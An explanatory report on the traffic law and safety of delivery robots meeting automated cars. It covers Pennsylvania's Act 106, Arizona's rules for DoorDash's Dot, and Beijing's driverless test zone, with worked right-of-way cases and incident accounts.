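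Operators could settle most of this by publishing, for each city and month, the distance their robots travel, the roads they cross and every contact with a person, vehicle or structure, including minor ones. For the cars, Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require mileage reports by month and location. NHTSA could also add "delivery robot" to the choices in the "Crash With" field, which would save researchers from searching thousands of descriptions for mentions of one.

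Of the missing figures, the number of times robotaxis and delivery robots meet may be the easiest to get. A robotaxi's sensors detect every robot it passes, so Waymo could search its driving logs for these meetings and find the distance, the speeds, the post-encroachment time and how hard the car braked in each one. With a few months of data from Los Angeles, Waymo could replace the guesses in the table with a measured number and use near misses in place of collisions, which are too rare to count.

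## Pennsylvania's law on delivery robots and the right of way

Driving logs could show which machine went first at a crosswalk, but in the United States, state law determines which one had the right of way. Pennsylvania's vehicle code has defined a delivery robot as a pedestrian since the end of January 2021, so an automated car there must treat a robot in much the same way as a person on foot.

Philadelphia has both delivery robots and automated cars. Avride's robots began delivering Uber Eats orders in the city centre on 10 March 2026. About a dozen are in the city at any time, travelling at up to 5 mph, according to Cuffe's *Philly delivery robots expand to Grubhub and Wonder* (2026). Waymo has tested its cars in the city since July 2025, but only with safety drivers at the wheel, according to PhillyVoice's *Waymo won't offer a timeline on when it will go fully driverless* (2026).

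### What Act 106 allows

Act 106 of 2020 became law without the signature of the governor, Tom Wolf. Republicans mostly supported it and Democrats mostly opposed it as a threat to jobs, according to Pittsburgh City Paper. Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1199* (2020), the text of the act, adds personal delivery devices to the code's definition of "pedestrian", alongside people on foot and in wheelchairs. A personal delivery device is a self-driving or remotely controlled ground device that carries goods and weighs no more than 550 pounds (249 kg) empty. It may be up to 32 inches wide, 42 inches long and 72 inches high. Under another clause, it is neither a vehicle nor a motor vehicle.

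The speed limit is 12 mph in pedestrian areas, which include crosswalks, and 25 mph on roadways and shoulders. Both limits are far above the speed of Philadelphia's robots. A 550-pound robot at 12 mph would carry about 3,600 joules, more than 60 times the energy of a 40 kg robot at walking pace. The act requires brakes that can stop the robot from 25 mph, but it doesn't specify a stopping distance. *Special Vehicles and Pedestrians*, chapter 35 of the state vehicle code, requires a bicycle's brakes to stop it within 15 feet from 15 mph.

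Operators need a yearly authorization from PennDOT, the state's transport department. If PennDOT does not approve a first application within 30 days, the application counts as approved. In the first phase, an employee must stay within 30 feet of the robot and keep it in sight. This phase normally lasts 90 to 180 days, but PennDOT can waive it for a company that certifies that it has operated safely elsewhere. In the second phase, an employee with a US driving licence monitors the robot remotely and must be able to take control. The act does not limit how many robots one employee may monitor. Avride had permission for second-phase operation in Philadelphia by October 2025, according to PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*.

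Unlike other pedestrians, the robot must also yield to all pedestrians and cyclists in a pedestrian area or safely go around them. Under a literal reading, two robots that meet there must each give way to the other, since the code counts both as pedestrians. A court would probably reject that reading, because the code's definitions do not apply where the context clearly indicates otherwise.

### Four encounters with an automated car

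| Encounter | Who must give way | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a crosswalk on green, car turning | Car | Whether the robot entered lawfully, if the signal has since changed |
| Robot crossing on red, car on green | Robot | Whether the operator has committed an offence |
| Robot travelling along the roadway | Robot | How it should yield to a car behind it |
| Robot leaving a driveway to enter the road | Robot | How close a car must be before the robot has to wait |

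Drivers must yield to pedestrians crossing on a walk signal, according to FindLaw's *Pedestrian-control signals*. Where there is only a traffic light, a car turning on green must yield to pedestrians "lawfully" in the crosswalk, under the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Traffic-control signals*. Where there are no signals, drivers must yield to a pedestrian crossing in a marked crosswalk, or in an unmarked one at an intersection, or face a $50 fine. Starship's 2022 advice that drivers need not wait for a robot at a zebra crossing would be wrong in Pennsylvania.

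The West Hollywood collision would also be treated differently under Pennsylvania law. Waymo's description of the robot as an "inanimate object" would not help the company, because the code makes the robot a pedestrian. The steady red hand would still matter. A pedestrian who started on the walk signal should continue to the pavement, but the code expressly tells drivers to yield only when the hand is flashing. When the hand is steady, a turning car's duty to yield depends on whether the robot is "lawfully" in the crosswalk, and therefore on when it left the kerb. A human driver who arrives halfway through the crossing seldom knows when that was. An automated car may have recorded it, but if the car arrived too late to do so, yielding is safer.

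Pedestrians must also not suddenly leave the kerb and "walk or run" into the path of a vehicle so close that it is a hazard. A robot rolls, but a court would be unlikely to excuse it on that ground. How close is too close depends on whether the car is automated. At 25 mph, a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 26 metres to stop. An automated car with a half-second delay needs about 15. A robot that sets off 20 metres ahead of the car would therefore endanger itself in front of the human driver but not in front of the automated car. The code applies the same test to both, and the robot may be unable to tell which kind of car is coming.

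A pedestrian must not enter the roadway on a steady red light, and a car with a green light has to yield only to pedestrians who are lawfully in the crosswalk. The car therefore has the right of way over a robot that crosses on red. Under these rules, the Tallinn bus would also have had the right of way. The car still has to try to avoid the robot, because Pennsylvania's ban on careless driving covers disregard for property as well as people.

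Penalizing the operator could be harder. Act 106 requires operators to follow the pedestrian rules in chapter 35, but the rules on traffic lights are in chapter 31. Chapter 35 lets local authorities decide by ordinance whether pedestrians must obey signals. The chapter 31 rule should apply to robots anyway, because they count as pedestrians throughout the code, but an operator could contest a fine in a town that has no such ordinance. The general fine for breaking Act 106 is $25 to $1,000, while a person on foot who breaks a chapter 35 rule usually pays $5.

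**Along the roadway.** A robot must use the shoulder where it can, then the pavement, and only then the outside edge of the roadway, whereas people on foot must use the pavement first. The road's speed limit must be 25 mph or less, unless the state or municipality has allowed robots on roads with limits of up to 35 mph. A pedestrian on the roadway must yield to all vehicles, so the robot must yield to cars.

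The rule that pedestrians must yield to cars works for a person, who must walk on the left of a two-way road with no shoulder and so can see oncoming cars and step aside. Robots have to travel in the same direction as traffic, so the nearest car approaches from behind. The act does not explain whether yielding means stopping, pulling over or keeping to the edge. A robot travelling at 25 mph in 25 mph traffic would count as a pedestrian and have to yield to cars that are not catching up with it. Drivers must leave four feet when they pass a bicycle, but that rule does not protect robots because they are not bicycles.

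**Leaving a driveway.** A robot that enters the road from a driveway is a pedestrian outside a crosswalk and must yield to all vehicles on the roadway. Crossing there may also be illegal. Act 106 requires a robot to cross at a crosswalk or similar area if one is available and practicable, and in urban districts pedestrians may cross between neighbouring junctions with traffic lights only at a marked crosswalk. Drivers entering or leaving a driveway must yield to pedestrians approaching on the pavement, so if the robot turns onto the pavement, a car pulling out of the next driveway must yield to it.

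A car's software would need the robot's exact position to apply these rules, because the robot has priority on the pavement in front of a driveway but loses it a metre away in the road.

### What the law requires of the car

Pennsylvania passed its automated-vehicle law, Act 130, in 2022, and most of it took effect in July 2023. *PA Governor Signs Autonomous Vehicle Bill* (Walters and Watkins, 2022) explains that a company may run cars with or without a driver once it has a certificate of compliance, which it obtains by certifying itself. A driverless car must be able to obey traffic law. If its driving system fails, the car must bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", or stable stop.

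Automated cars must let delivery robots go first at crosswalks because the cars' software must be able to comply with traffic law. This includes the pedestrian rules, even though they address "the driver of a vehicle" and a driverless car has nobody in the driving seat. A car that recognised robots only as obstacles to avoid would not meet this standard.

Neither Act 106, which covers delivery robots, nor Act 130, which covers automated vehicles, contains a rule about the other machine. An earlier version of Act 130, Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2398* (2022), mentions robots only to exclude them from its definition of a highly automated vehicle. In its guidance, PennDOT (2024) confirms the exclusion and explains that robots count as pedestrians. The bill for Act 106 gave robot operators a seat on the state's advisory committee for automated vehicles, but PennDOT's 2024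 list of the committee's members includes no such seat.

| | Delivery robot | Automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Pedestrian | Motor vehicle |
| Minimum insurance | $100,000 per incident | $1,000,000 per accident |
| Notice to the municipality before starting | 30 days | 10 days |
| After a crash | Operator reports injury or damage within 24 hours, if PennDOT requires it | Car stops and stays at or near the scene; company contacts the police |

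The rules for a larger driverless delivery vehicle are closer to those for a car. The version of the law published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, has a category for low-speed goods vehicles without occupants. These vehicles may generally use roads with speed limits of up to 35 mph and need the $1 million cover.

### Insurance and blame

In a crash like the one in Tallinn, the robot's minimum cover of $100,000 would come to only about $11,000 for each of nine injured passengers. If a court found the operator liable for more, the passengers would depend on its having the money or more insurance than the law requires. The tenfold difference in cover makes sense given the damage each machine can do by hitting someone, but less sense for injuries that happen when a larger vehicle brakes for a robot.

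Because Act 106 does not divide fault between a robot's operator and a driver, Pennsylvania's general negligence rule applies. That rule reduces a party's compensation by its share of the fault and bars anyone more than half to blame from recovering anything. California has no such bar, so Serve could recover part of its repair costs there even if a court found it mostly to blame for the West Hollywood collision, while under Pennsylvania's rule it would get nothing. In Pennsylvania, evidence about the signal and the robot's position could therefore determine whether an operator recovers anything.

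Under the act, the state and its municipalities have no duty to make streets safe for robots, and operators cannot sue them for damage to a robot or its cargo.

### The Philadelphia collision of May 2026

A driver and a delivery robot collided in central Philadelphia in May 2026, according to 6abc's *Delivery robot has run-in with driver in Center City Philadelphia* (2026), published on the 13th. The impact briefly knocked the robot off course and dented its tyre, but it drove on after a short pause. A witness, Ashley Oteri, said its screen showed heart-shaped eyes after the collision. It was probably one of Avride's robots, which have animated eyes.

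The report does not give the signal, the location on the street or either party's direction, so it cannot establish who should have given way. The driver broke the law if the robot was crossing on a walk signal, but the robot did if it was crossing between junctions or on red. These facts would come from the robot's cameras, so Avride would hold the best evidence in a dispute about its own conduct, as Starship does in Tallinn.

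The law is unclear about what a driver must do after hitting a delivery robot. The robot counts as a pedestrian for right of way, but it cannot suffer the bodily injury that triggers a driver's most serious duties after a crash, so the rules for damaged property apply. If someone is attending the property, the driver must give that person his or her details. If it is unattended, the driver must find the owner or leave a note. A robot that an employee is monitoring from another building is not clearly attended or unattended. Act 106 helps in practice because it requires the robot to display its operator's name and telephone number.

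The robot's departure also shows a gap in the law, because duties to stay at the scene apply to drivers of vehicles and a robot is not a vehicle. An operator's application must describe how it will clear a disabled robot from the road and exchange insurance details within 24 hours, but a robot that can still move has no express duty to wait. The robot could have left even if a driverless Waymo had hit it, though the Waymo would have had to stop and wait while its company called the police.

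PennDOT can require the operator to report a collision that damages property, even if the only damage is a dented tyre, to the department and the city's police. Operators must also list their accidents when they renew their authorization each year, and the public can request that list under the state's Right-to-Know Law. The renewal application also includes the number of trips each robot has made, but that number is confidential, so the public cannot use these records to calculate an accident rate.

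PennDOT estimated that Avride had eight robots in Philadelphia before an expansion in June, and Avride said in May that each made ten trips a day on average. At that rate, the robots would have made roughly 5,000 trips from 10 March to 13 May. By the same calculation used for robotaxis, one collision in 5,000 trips is consistent with a true rate as high as about 1 in 1,100. This collision is known only because someone filmed it.

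### Texas and Virginia

Texas limits robots to 10 mph in pedestrian areas and lets them use the side of a roadway or the shoulder, according to the Texas Legislature. The important difference from Pennsylvania's law is that Texas requires robots to yield to all other traffic, not only to pedestrians and cyclists. The first draft of Pennsylvania's Act 106 had the same rule, but legislators replaced it.

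In the first of the four encounters, the Texas rule would instead require the robot to let the turning car go. That rule has some merit, since a robot loses little by waiting and braking could hurt people in the car. But a robot already halfway across can yield only by stopping in the road, which is where the West Hollywood robot got into trouble. Drivers and automated cars would also have to distinguish robots from people to determine who should go first. Pennsylvania's rule is safer when an automated car can't clearly identify what it has detected, because the car must yield to both children and robots at a crosswalk.

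Virginia lets delivery robots use any sidewalk or crosswalk in the state. A robot may use the side of a road only if neither is available and the speed limit is 25 mph or less, according to the Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices*. Pennsylvania prefers the shoulder to the sidewalk, which keeps robots away from pedestrians but puts them nearer to cars. The difference matters to Avride, which announced in October 2026 that it would expand in Philadelphia and to Arlington County, Virginia.

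### Objections from disabled people

Pedestrian and accessibility groups and unions such as the Teamsters have been among the main opponents of such laws, according to Pittsburgh City Paper. One of the best-known incidents happened in Pittsburgh in 2019, the year before Act 106. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, wrote that a Starship robot had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed while she was crossing a busy street. The University of Pittsburgh suspended its robot trial.

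Act 106's width limit of 32 inches supports some of these objections. Federal accessibility standards allow 30 inches for a wheelchair and require 60-inch-wide passing places on narrow routes. A robot of the maximum width would leave 28 inches there, too little for the wheelchair to pass. Starship's robots are about 22 inches wide and would leave 38 inches, which suggests that legislators could have set a narrower limit without banning existing machines.

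Blind pedestrians also lose a protection. The code requires the driver of a vehicle to yield to a blind person with a white cane or guide dog, and to stop if necessary, but this duty does not apply to a robot because it is not a vehicle. The robot may instead "safely navigate around" the person, which may alarm someone who cannot see it even if it never touches them.

Operators reply that their robots slow down or stop near people. This reduces the risk of a collision, but a robot that stops on a ramp can still block a wheelchair user. Companies can also argue that deliveries help people who find it hard to shop. That benefit is limited because Avride's robots cannot climb stairs or enter buildings, so customers have to collect their food from the pavement.

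### State rules or city rules

Act 106 gives PennDOT almost all the power over delivery robots. A municipality can allow them on roads with limits of 25 to 35 mph. It can also ban them from a road or pavement, but only after consulting the operator and finding that they would be a hazard there. Otherwise it may not regulate how the robots operate, so Philadelphia has no clear power to cap their number or keep them off crowded pavements at lunchtime.

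The best argument for state rules is that the right of way could otherwise vary between municipalities. Pennsylvania has more than 2,500 of them, and automated vehicles regularly cross their boundaries. PennDOT's *Current Certificate Holders* lists 16 municipalities in the Pittsburgh operating area of Aurora, a self-driving vehicle company. If robots had priority at crosswalks in only some of them, an automated car would need to change its behaviour whenever it crossed into a municipality with a different rule, and a human driver would be unlikely to remember to.

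That argument does not extend to how many robots a neighbourhood should have or where they should wait, because those questions depend on the width of the pavements and the number of people on them. In Chicago, a group of Coco robots blocked a pavement one morning in August 2026. The company blamed a "deployment error" that made several robots change route at once as they left their station, according to 6abc's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged, so operators in Pennsylvania would not have to report a similar event as an accident. Chicago's council can respond by changing the conditions of its trial or letting it lapse, but Philadelphia's council would first have to show that the robots were a hazard.

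Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, regularly stood in front of delivery robots in Philadelphia, and police arrested her in October 2026 (Sottile, 2026, *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*). Act 106 requires the robot to yield to her or go around her. It does not make blocking a robot an offence, so a charge would have to rest on another law.

Philadelphia's city council is considering a tax on robot deliveries and robotaxi rides, which Councilmember Jim Harrity proposed on 29 October 2026. The tax would be 5 percent of the cost of each robot delivery, with a minimum of 50 cents, and 5 percent of each robotaxi fare, with a minimum of $1, according to PhillyVoice's *Philly considers new tax on Uber Eats robots and Waymo driverless taxis* (2026). Harrity wants the money to replace lost wage and business taxes and to fund free transit passes for low-income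 residents, as WHYY's *Philly council member proposes tax on driverless vehicles, delivery robots* (2026) reports. The 50-cent minimum would apply to deliveries costing less than $10, so the tax would be a larger share of the cost of small orders.

Operators could argue that the tax regulates robots in a way Act 106 forbids. The city could answer that the tax raises money and does not control how a robot operates. The tax would probably reduce deliveries, and therefore the number of times robots cross in front of cars, but it would not make individual crossings safer.

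## DoorDash's road-going robot in greater Phoenix

In greater Phoenix, DoorDash runs a delivery robot called Dot that can reach Arizona's limit of 20 mph. The company unveiled Dot on 30 September 2025 and designed it to collect an order from a restaurant, travel in a bike lane or street, and deliver to the customer's driveway. Philadelphia's robots travel at walking pace, although Pennsylvania would let them reach 25 mph on some roads.

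### The machine and where it runs

Dot is a red, four-wheeled electric robot that weighs 350 pounds (159 kg) and stands 4 feet 6 inches (1.37 metres) tall. It is tall enough to show above a car's bonnet, but a parked SUV can hide it. Tang and Rege (2025), in *Engineering Autonomy for Local Commerce*, list eight outside cameras, four radar units and three lidars, which DoorDash planned to replace with cheaper ones. In the driving software, a neural network predicts what other road users will do and how Dot should respond, and a search program looks for a safe path. DoorDash trains the network partly by having it imitate examples of driving and partly by trial and error.

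DoorDash names the places Dot can travel but has not published the rule its software uses to choose among them. A DoorDash manager told a city advisory board that Dot travels mostly in bike lanes, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Robot in your bike lane?* (2026). It can also use pavements, driveways and streets. According to DoorDash's *Meet Dot*, it moves at biking speed on roads and walking speed on pavements.

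Dot's first service areas were near Arizona State University's Tempe campus and across most of Mesa, according to Arizona Technology Council's *DoorDash rolls out robots in Tempe and Mesa*. By June 2026 it was also delivering in Chandler. Waymo's cars operate in the same three cities and were already carrying Uber Eats orders there in 2024, according to Waymo's *Phoenix residents can now experience Uber Eats delivery* (2024). Dot made its first delivery outside Arizona in March 2026, in Fremont, California. DoorDash is also testing it in Salt Lake City's winter weather, but customers there cannot order from it yet.

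### Arizona's rules

Arizona treats Dot as a personal delivery device, the same category as a Starship robot. A 2018 law limited these devices to 200 pounds and 7 mph unless a local authority allowed more, so Dot would have been too heavy and too fast. The Arizona Legislature's 2020 act dropped the weight limit and allows 12 mph in pedestrian areas, which include crosswalks, and 20 mph "on the side or shoulder of a highway". *Personal delivery device*, a page on an Arizona cycling-law website, notes that the new rules also removed the restriction to roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less. FedEx, which was developing its own robot, spoke at a hearing on the bill. The bill passed the Senate 29–0 and the House 31–29.

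A robot that follows Arizona's 2020 act is not a vehicle. It is not a pedestrian either, because the state defines a pedestrian as a person on foot or using a wheelchair or similar device. The 2018 law gave robots the rights and duties of pedestrians, but the 2020 act mentions only the duties. Arizona Revised Statutes' *Operation requirements* also requires a robot to yield to all other traffic. A car turning across a crosswalk would therefore probably have priority over Dot in Arizona, whereas in Pennsylvania the robot would have priority.

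Cyclists have a stronger legal position than Dot. A person riding a bicycle on a roadway or shoulder has the rights and duties of a vehicle's driver, under a rule reprinted in the Arizona State Senate's *bicycles; mobility devices; speed limits* (2025). If a cyclist and Dot are in the same bike lane, a driver turning across it must yield to the cyclist, but Dot must yield to the driver. An automated car would have to tell the two apart to apply the law correctly.

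The act has two gaps, according to the cycling-law page. It does not define the "side" of a highway, so it is unclear how far into a traffic lane Dot may go, for example to pass a parked truck. It also does not set a direction of travel. Pedestrians on a road without a pavement must face the traffic, and a robot that did the same would meet cyclists head-on. Dot at 20 mph and a cyclist at 12 mph would close a 30-metre gap in about two seconds. DoorDash is unlikely to run Dot that way, but the law does not clearly forbid it.

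Arizona's cities have little power to slow Dot down. They can ban robots from particular zones or at particular hours to protect public safety. They can also lower the speed limit in pedestrian areas, but not below 7 mph. Fremont, California, negotiated lower speeds in its permit, according to the City of Fremont's *DoorDash Delivery Robots*.

| Where Dot travels | Arizona's limit | Fremont's permit |
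|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 12 mph, or as low as 7 mph if the city chooses | 5 mph |
| Bike lane | 20 mph, if the lane counts as the "side" of the road | 16 mph |
| Neighbourhood street | 20 mph, on the side or shoulder | 20 mph |

Tempe could not copy Fremont's pavement limit, and the act gives it no clear power to set a lower limit in bike lanes.

### Conflicts with cars

A car travelling at 30 mph closes on Dot much more slowly than on a sidewalk robot, but it also takes longer to pass Dot. If the car pulls out 10 metres behind the robot and pulls back in 10 metres ahead of it, it has to gain about 26 metres, including the lengths of both vehicles. That takes 2.2 seconds and 30 metres of road if the robot is moving at walking pace, and 5.8 seconds and nearly 80 metres if Dot is doing 20 mph. On a two-lane street, the car spends all of that time partly in the oncoming lane.

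Many main roads in the Phoenix suburbs have limits of 40 or 45 mph, where Dot's speed helps less. A car at 45 mph closes on it at 25 mph, about as fast as a car at 30 mph closes on a sidewalk robot.

A car turning right across a bike lane may cut across the path of a Dot it has just overtaken. At 10 mph, the car takes about 1.4 seconds to clear a lane 1.5 metres wide. A Dot 10 metres away and travelling at 20 mph would arrive in 1.1 seconds. To stop in time after a half-second delay, it would have to brake at about 7 m/s², which is hard braking even for a car. At Fremont's 16 mph, it would need only 4 m/s². DoorDash has not published how hard Dot can brake.

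A robotaxi dropping off a passenger causes a similar problem if it stops across the bike lane. Dot then has to wait behind the car, move onto the sidewalk or go around through the traffic lane. DoorDash says it tested Dot with trucks blocking bike lanes, but it doesn't say which option the software chooses. Waiting may delay a delivery by a minute, but it is the safest option, because a car coming up in the traffic lane may not be prepared for the robot to pull out.

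Dot enters the road from the sidewalk at about walking pace and then speeds up, so for a few seconds it is as exposed as a sidewalk robot in a traffic lane. If it accelerates from 5 mph to 20 mph at 1.5 m/s², it needs about 4.5 seconds, and a car behind it at a steady 30 mph gains 35 metres on it in that time.

The change of speed may also make Dot's movements harder for the car to predict. Dot moves like a pedestrian on the pavement, but a minute later it can be moving like a cyclist or, on a quiet street, keeping up with slow cars. Software that expected Dot to continue at walking pace would be wrong as soon as the robot joined a bike lane. Dot's own software must also handle these changes, and in 2025 Tang and Rege wrote that DoorDash was still building a single model for road driving, pavements and the transitions between them.

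### Incidents so far

In the best-documented incident, in June 2026, a Dot on its way to a customer in Chandler rolled into a police operation where a SWAT team was using flash-bang explosives on the window of a house, according to KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026). Officers ordered the robot to leave, but it did not. They eventually contacted DoorDash, and a technician came and loaded it onto a truck, according to FindLaw. DoorDash said the robot had "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting.

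Stopping was reasonable once Dot was inside the cordon, but the same design can cause problems on the road. DoorDash says remote operators can help a robot in difficulty, yet in Chandler a technician had to remove it in person. A Dot that stopped in a bike lane might block it for just as long, and every cyclist would have to move into car traffic.

AZ Big Media's *Who's at fault if DoorDash red delivery robots crash* reports, without dates or numbers, that Dots sometimes cut into traffic lanes and roll through crosswalks. Its main source is an executive at an injury law firm, which would profit from such cases. She calls the robots "short" and "hard to see", while DoorDash calls them highly visible. The article lists the operating company, manufacturer, remote operator and programmer as possible defendants. Arizona law treats the company as the operator when deciding whether a robot broke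 traffic law, but leaves open who pays for injuries.

In September 2026, a DoorDash representative said Dot's work in Arizona had replaced car deliveries that would have burned 11,252 gallons of petrol, which gives a rough idea of how far Dot has travelled. At 25 miles to the gallon, those deliveries would have covered about 280,000 miles. Even if Dot had driven that whole distance without a crash, its true crash rate could be as high as 11 per million miles, more than twice the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers in the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied.

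Unlike sidewalk robots, Dot may fall under the federal reporting order, because it runs mostly in bike lanes, which are part of the road. Arizona does not classify Dot as a vehicle, but that would not bind NHTSA. DoorDash is not on the order's April 2025 list of companies, but that list predates Dot's launch.

### Is 20 mph the right speed?

DoorDash wanted a machine between a robotaxi and a sidewalk robot. Tang told Restaurant Dive that cars cannot bring food to the door and that sidewalk robots are slow and can travel only short distances. DoorDash considers Dot best for trips of under 4 miles. Tang's point about distance is sound, because a 4-mile trip takes 12 minutes at 20 mph but an hour at a sidewalk robot's 4 mph, and the food would be cold by then.

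The company also argues that Dot is safer for other road users because it weighs less than a tenth as much as an average new car. A cyclist who writes about Arizona's traffic law agrees in *Doordash Dot and Polar Labs' Personal Delivery Device*, calling such robots a net gain for safety because they are far less likely than cars to injure anyone seriously. That is probably right for trips that would otherwise go by car, since Dot at full speed has about a thirtieth of the kinetic energy of a robotaxi at 30 mph. But it has more than a hundred times the energy of a sidewalk robot, and even sidewalk robots have prompted lawsuits over injuries.

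Some of Dot's trips will also replace bicycle trips. Bopp (2026) reports in *San Jose cyclists may soon have to share bike lanes* that, according to DoorDash's data, couriers on bikes, e-bikes and scooters reach restaurants about 15 percent faster than those in cars. Kevin Armstrong, a San José cyclist, worries about robots getting confused, stuck or in the way. "I don't want to be dodging robots," he says in the same article.

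A bike lane also leaves little room for passing. Dot fits through most doors, so it may be about 30 inches wide. Next to a bicycle with 24-inch handlebars, it would leave 6 inches in a five-foot lane. A cyclist riding at 12 mph is 8 mph slower than Dot, so Dot must either slow down and follow or pull out into car traffic to pass. Each time it pulls out, it could also come into conflict with a car.

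The reverse case, with a faster cyclist behind the robot, was a concern before Dot. In 2021, Refraction AI was testing a bike-lane robot in Austin that would eventually travel at 15 mph. Texas Public Radio (2021) reported that cyclists there wondered how it would move out of their way beside cars doing 30 mph or more. Arizona's duty to yield does not specify how a robot should do this. The obvious way is to pull over to the kerb and stop, if there is room.

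In 2026, San José's transport officials drafted permit rules for all delivery robots, with a 5 mph limit on pavements and crosswalks, and planned a yearlong trial of Dot in bike lanes. Ramses Madou, a manager in the city's transport department, said the city would have to ask, "Is it negatively affecting bicyclists?", according to San José Spotlight's *San Jose to develop regulations for delivery robots*. Officials also discussed requiring audible alerts and banning robots from stopping in bike lanes. Toronto banned delivery robots from pavements and bike lanes in 2021, according to Policy Options.

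Fremont's 16 mph limit looks like the better compromise. A 4-mile trip at that speed takes 15 minutes, only three more than at 20 mph. The robot passes fewer cyclists, with a smaller difference in speed, and needs much less room to stop for a turning car. The extra 4 mph is easier to justify on a street without a bike lane, where cars are the main danger.

DoorDash is also trying to shape the law in New Mexico, where it gave legislators a model law in July 2026 and suggested $100,000 of insurance per robot, according to Montaño (2026) in *DoorDash is laying the groundwork to bring autonomous deliveries to NM*. Arizona requires the same minimum insurance for a 40 kg robot as for Dot.

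### One dispatcher, two kinds of machine

DoorDash also delivers in Waymo's automated cars in greater Phoenix, where the service began on 2 December 2025 for orders from DashMart, DoorDash's own convenience stores. The customer walks out to the car and unlocks its boot with the DoorDash app, according to Waymo (2025). If the car has stopped across a bike lane, the customer may be standing in the lane behind it, where Dot could be approaching.

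DoorDash's Autonomous Delivery Platform assigns each order to a human courier, a robot, a drone or a car from its partner Waymo (DoorDash, 2025). Because it dispatches both cars and robots, the platform could prevent some conflicts between them. It could stagger their arrivals at the same store, give them separate loading spots, or route Dot around a street where a Waymo is unloading. Two rival companies cannot coordinate their vehicles this way because neither has the other's orders.

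The platform gives DoorDash limited control, though, because Waymo's own system drives the car. DoorDash could choose when a car comes but not whether it gives way to Dot at a crosswalk. Most Waymo cars that pass a Dot are on passenger trips that DoorDash did not book. DoorDash does not say that it uses the platform to keep cars and robots apart. Its launch statement (DoorDash, 2025) lists speed, cost, location and experience as the factors in each choice.

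Avride could do more because it builds both robotaxis and delivery robots, and some of the same software runs on both. It had 200 robotaxis in April 2026. Its cars began carrying Uber passengers in central Dallas in December 2025, a year after its robots started delivering there. The company could train its cars to recognise its own robots with near certainty. A robot could also send its next move to nearby Avride cars before it moved. With such a message, the Waymo in West Hollywood would have had advance notice that the robot was about to set off again.

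Avride does not appear to have said that its cars and robots exchange anything of the kind. If they did, it would cover only encounters between Avride's own vehicles, and Waymo's cars also drive in Dallas. With shared software, the car and the robot could also have the same blind spot and fail together, as Serve's sensors did in Chicago.

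## Robotaxis and delivery vehicles in Beijing's test zone

The Beijing High-level Automated Driving Demonstration Zone, in the south-east of the city, was launched in September 2020. A single public office there oversees robotaxis and driverless delivery vehicles from rival companies, and the city has put sensors beside the roads to help these vehicles detect each other. A company that runs both cars and robots can coordinate only its own machines, so the zone is a test of whether a city can coordinate vehicles from different companies.

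### Size, fleet and speeds

The zone began with two roads and now covers 600 square kilometres across three districts, having first grown to 60, according to Hao's *City drives forward development of autonomous vehicle technology* (2025). That is about twice the area Waymo's cars cover in Los Angeles. Xinhua's *Beijing Plans to Vastly Expand Autonomous Driving Test Area* (2024) reports that the zone's director, Wang Lei, announced an extension to about 3,000 square kilometres in October 2024. Progress has been slower than his announcement suggested, as the city's plan for 2026 to 2030, 北京市政府's *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划*, still gives 600 square kilometres for 2025. The plan aims to cover everything inside the Sixth Ring Road, 2,260 square kilometres, by 2030.

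More than 1,500 vehicles have driven over 70 million kilometres in the zone, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026). They have eight uses, including robotaxis, deliveries, mobile shops, street sweeping and patrols. An earlier fleet of 811 vehicles from 28 companies included 442 passenger vehicles and 340 delivery and retail vehicles, according to slides from the zone's office, *Beijing's Exploration in the Autonomous Driving Industry Development*. If those proportions still hold, the zone now has about 800 passenger vehicles and 600 delivery and retail vehicles.

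Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run robotaxis in Beijing's test zone, and Neolix and JD.com run delivery vehicles there, according to CGTN (2024). DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, began driverless passenger trials in Beijing in September 2026 (Monika, 2026).

Robotaxis may use 40 kilometres of expressway between Yizhuang, the core of the zone, and Daxing airport, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Robotaxis Get Green Light for Airport Run*. Delivery vehicles may not exceed 15 km/h. On an ordinary city road, a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h is therefore going at least 35 km/h faster than the delivery vehicles it passes.

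### Rules that treat a delivery vehicle like a bicycle

On 25 May 2021 the zone published rules for delivery vehicles and issued the first permits, to JD.com, Meituan and Neolix. Zhang (2021) reported in *Beijing Permits Driverless Delivery Vehicles to Use Open Roads in Pilot Area* that the rules regulated them as non-motor vehicles, a category in Chinese law that mainly covers bicycles and electric bicycles. Delivery vehicles had to stay in non-motor lanes, could not normally overtake, and had to give a light or voice signal at corners with poor visibility. Each vehicle initially needed one driver on the spot and another at a remote desk.

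City-wide measures from 2023, 北京市交通委员会's *北京市无人配送车道路测试与商业示范管理办法（试行）*, kept the lane and the speed cap. Officials are to manage the vehicles "with reference to" non-motor vehicles, which applies bicycle rules to them without classifying them as bicycles. The vehicles are much bulkier than a bicycle, at up to 3 metres long, 1.1 metres wide and 1.7 metres high.

The delivery vehicles' non-motor status makes the right of way at junctions fairly clear. Under China's general traffic regulations, a turning vehicle must not obstruct vehicles going straight, including non-motor ones. A robotaxi turning right across the non-motor lane must therefore yield to a delivery vehicle going straight. Pennsylvania also requires a turning car to yield to a robot on a crosswalk, while Arizona probably gives the car priority.

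It is less clear who must yield when something blocks the non-motor lane. The 2023 measures let a delivery vehicle use the adjacent motor lane, as long as it returns promptly. The general regulations let cyclists do the same and require motor vehicles to slow down and yield to them. The measures don't repeat this requirement, so a robotaxi company could argue that its cars have no such duty towards a delivery vehicle.

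A delivery vehicle travelling at 15 km/h takes 6 seconds to cover 25 metres in the motor lane while getting round a parked van. In that time, a car at a steady 50 km/h gains 58 metres on it, so a car that starts closer than that has to slow down. If the car brakes gently after a half-second delay, it needs a gap of only about 21 metres to slow to the delivery vehicle's speed, so the manoeuvre is safe if the delivery vehicle checks behind it properly.

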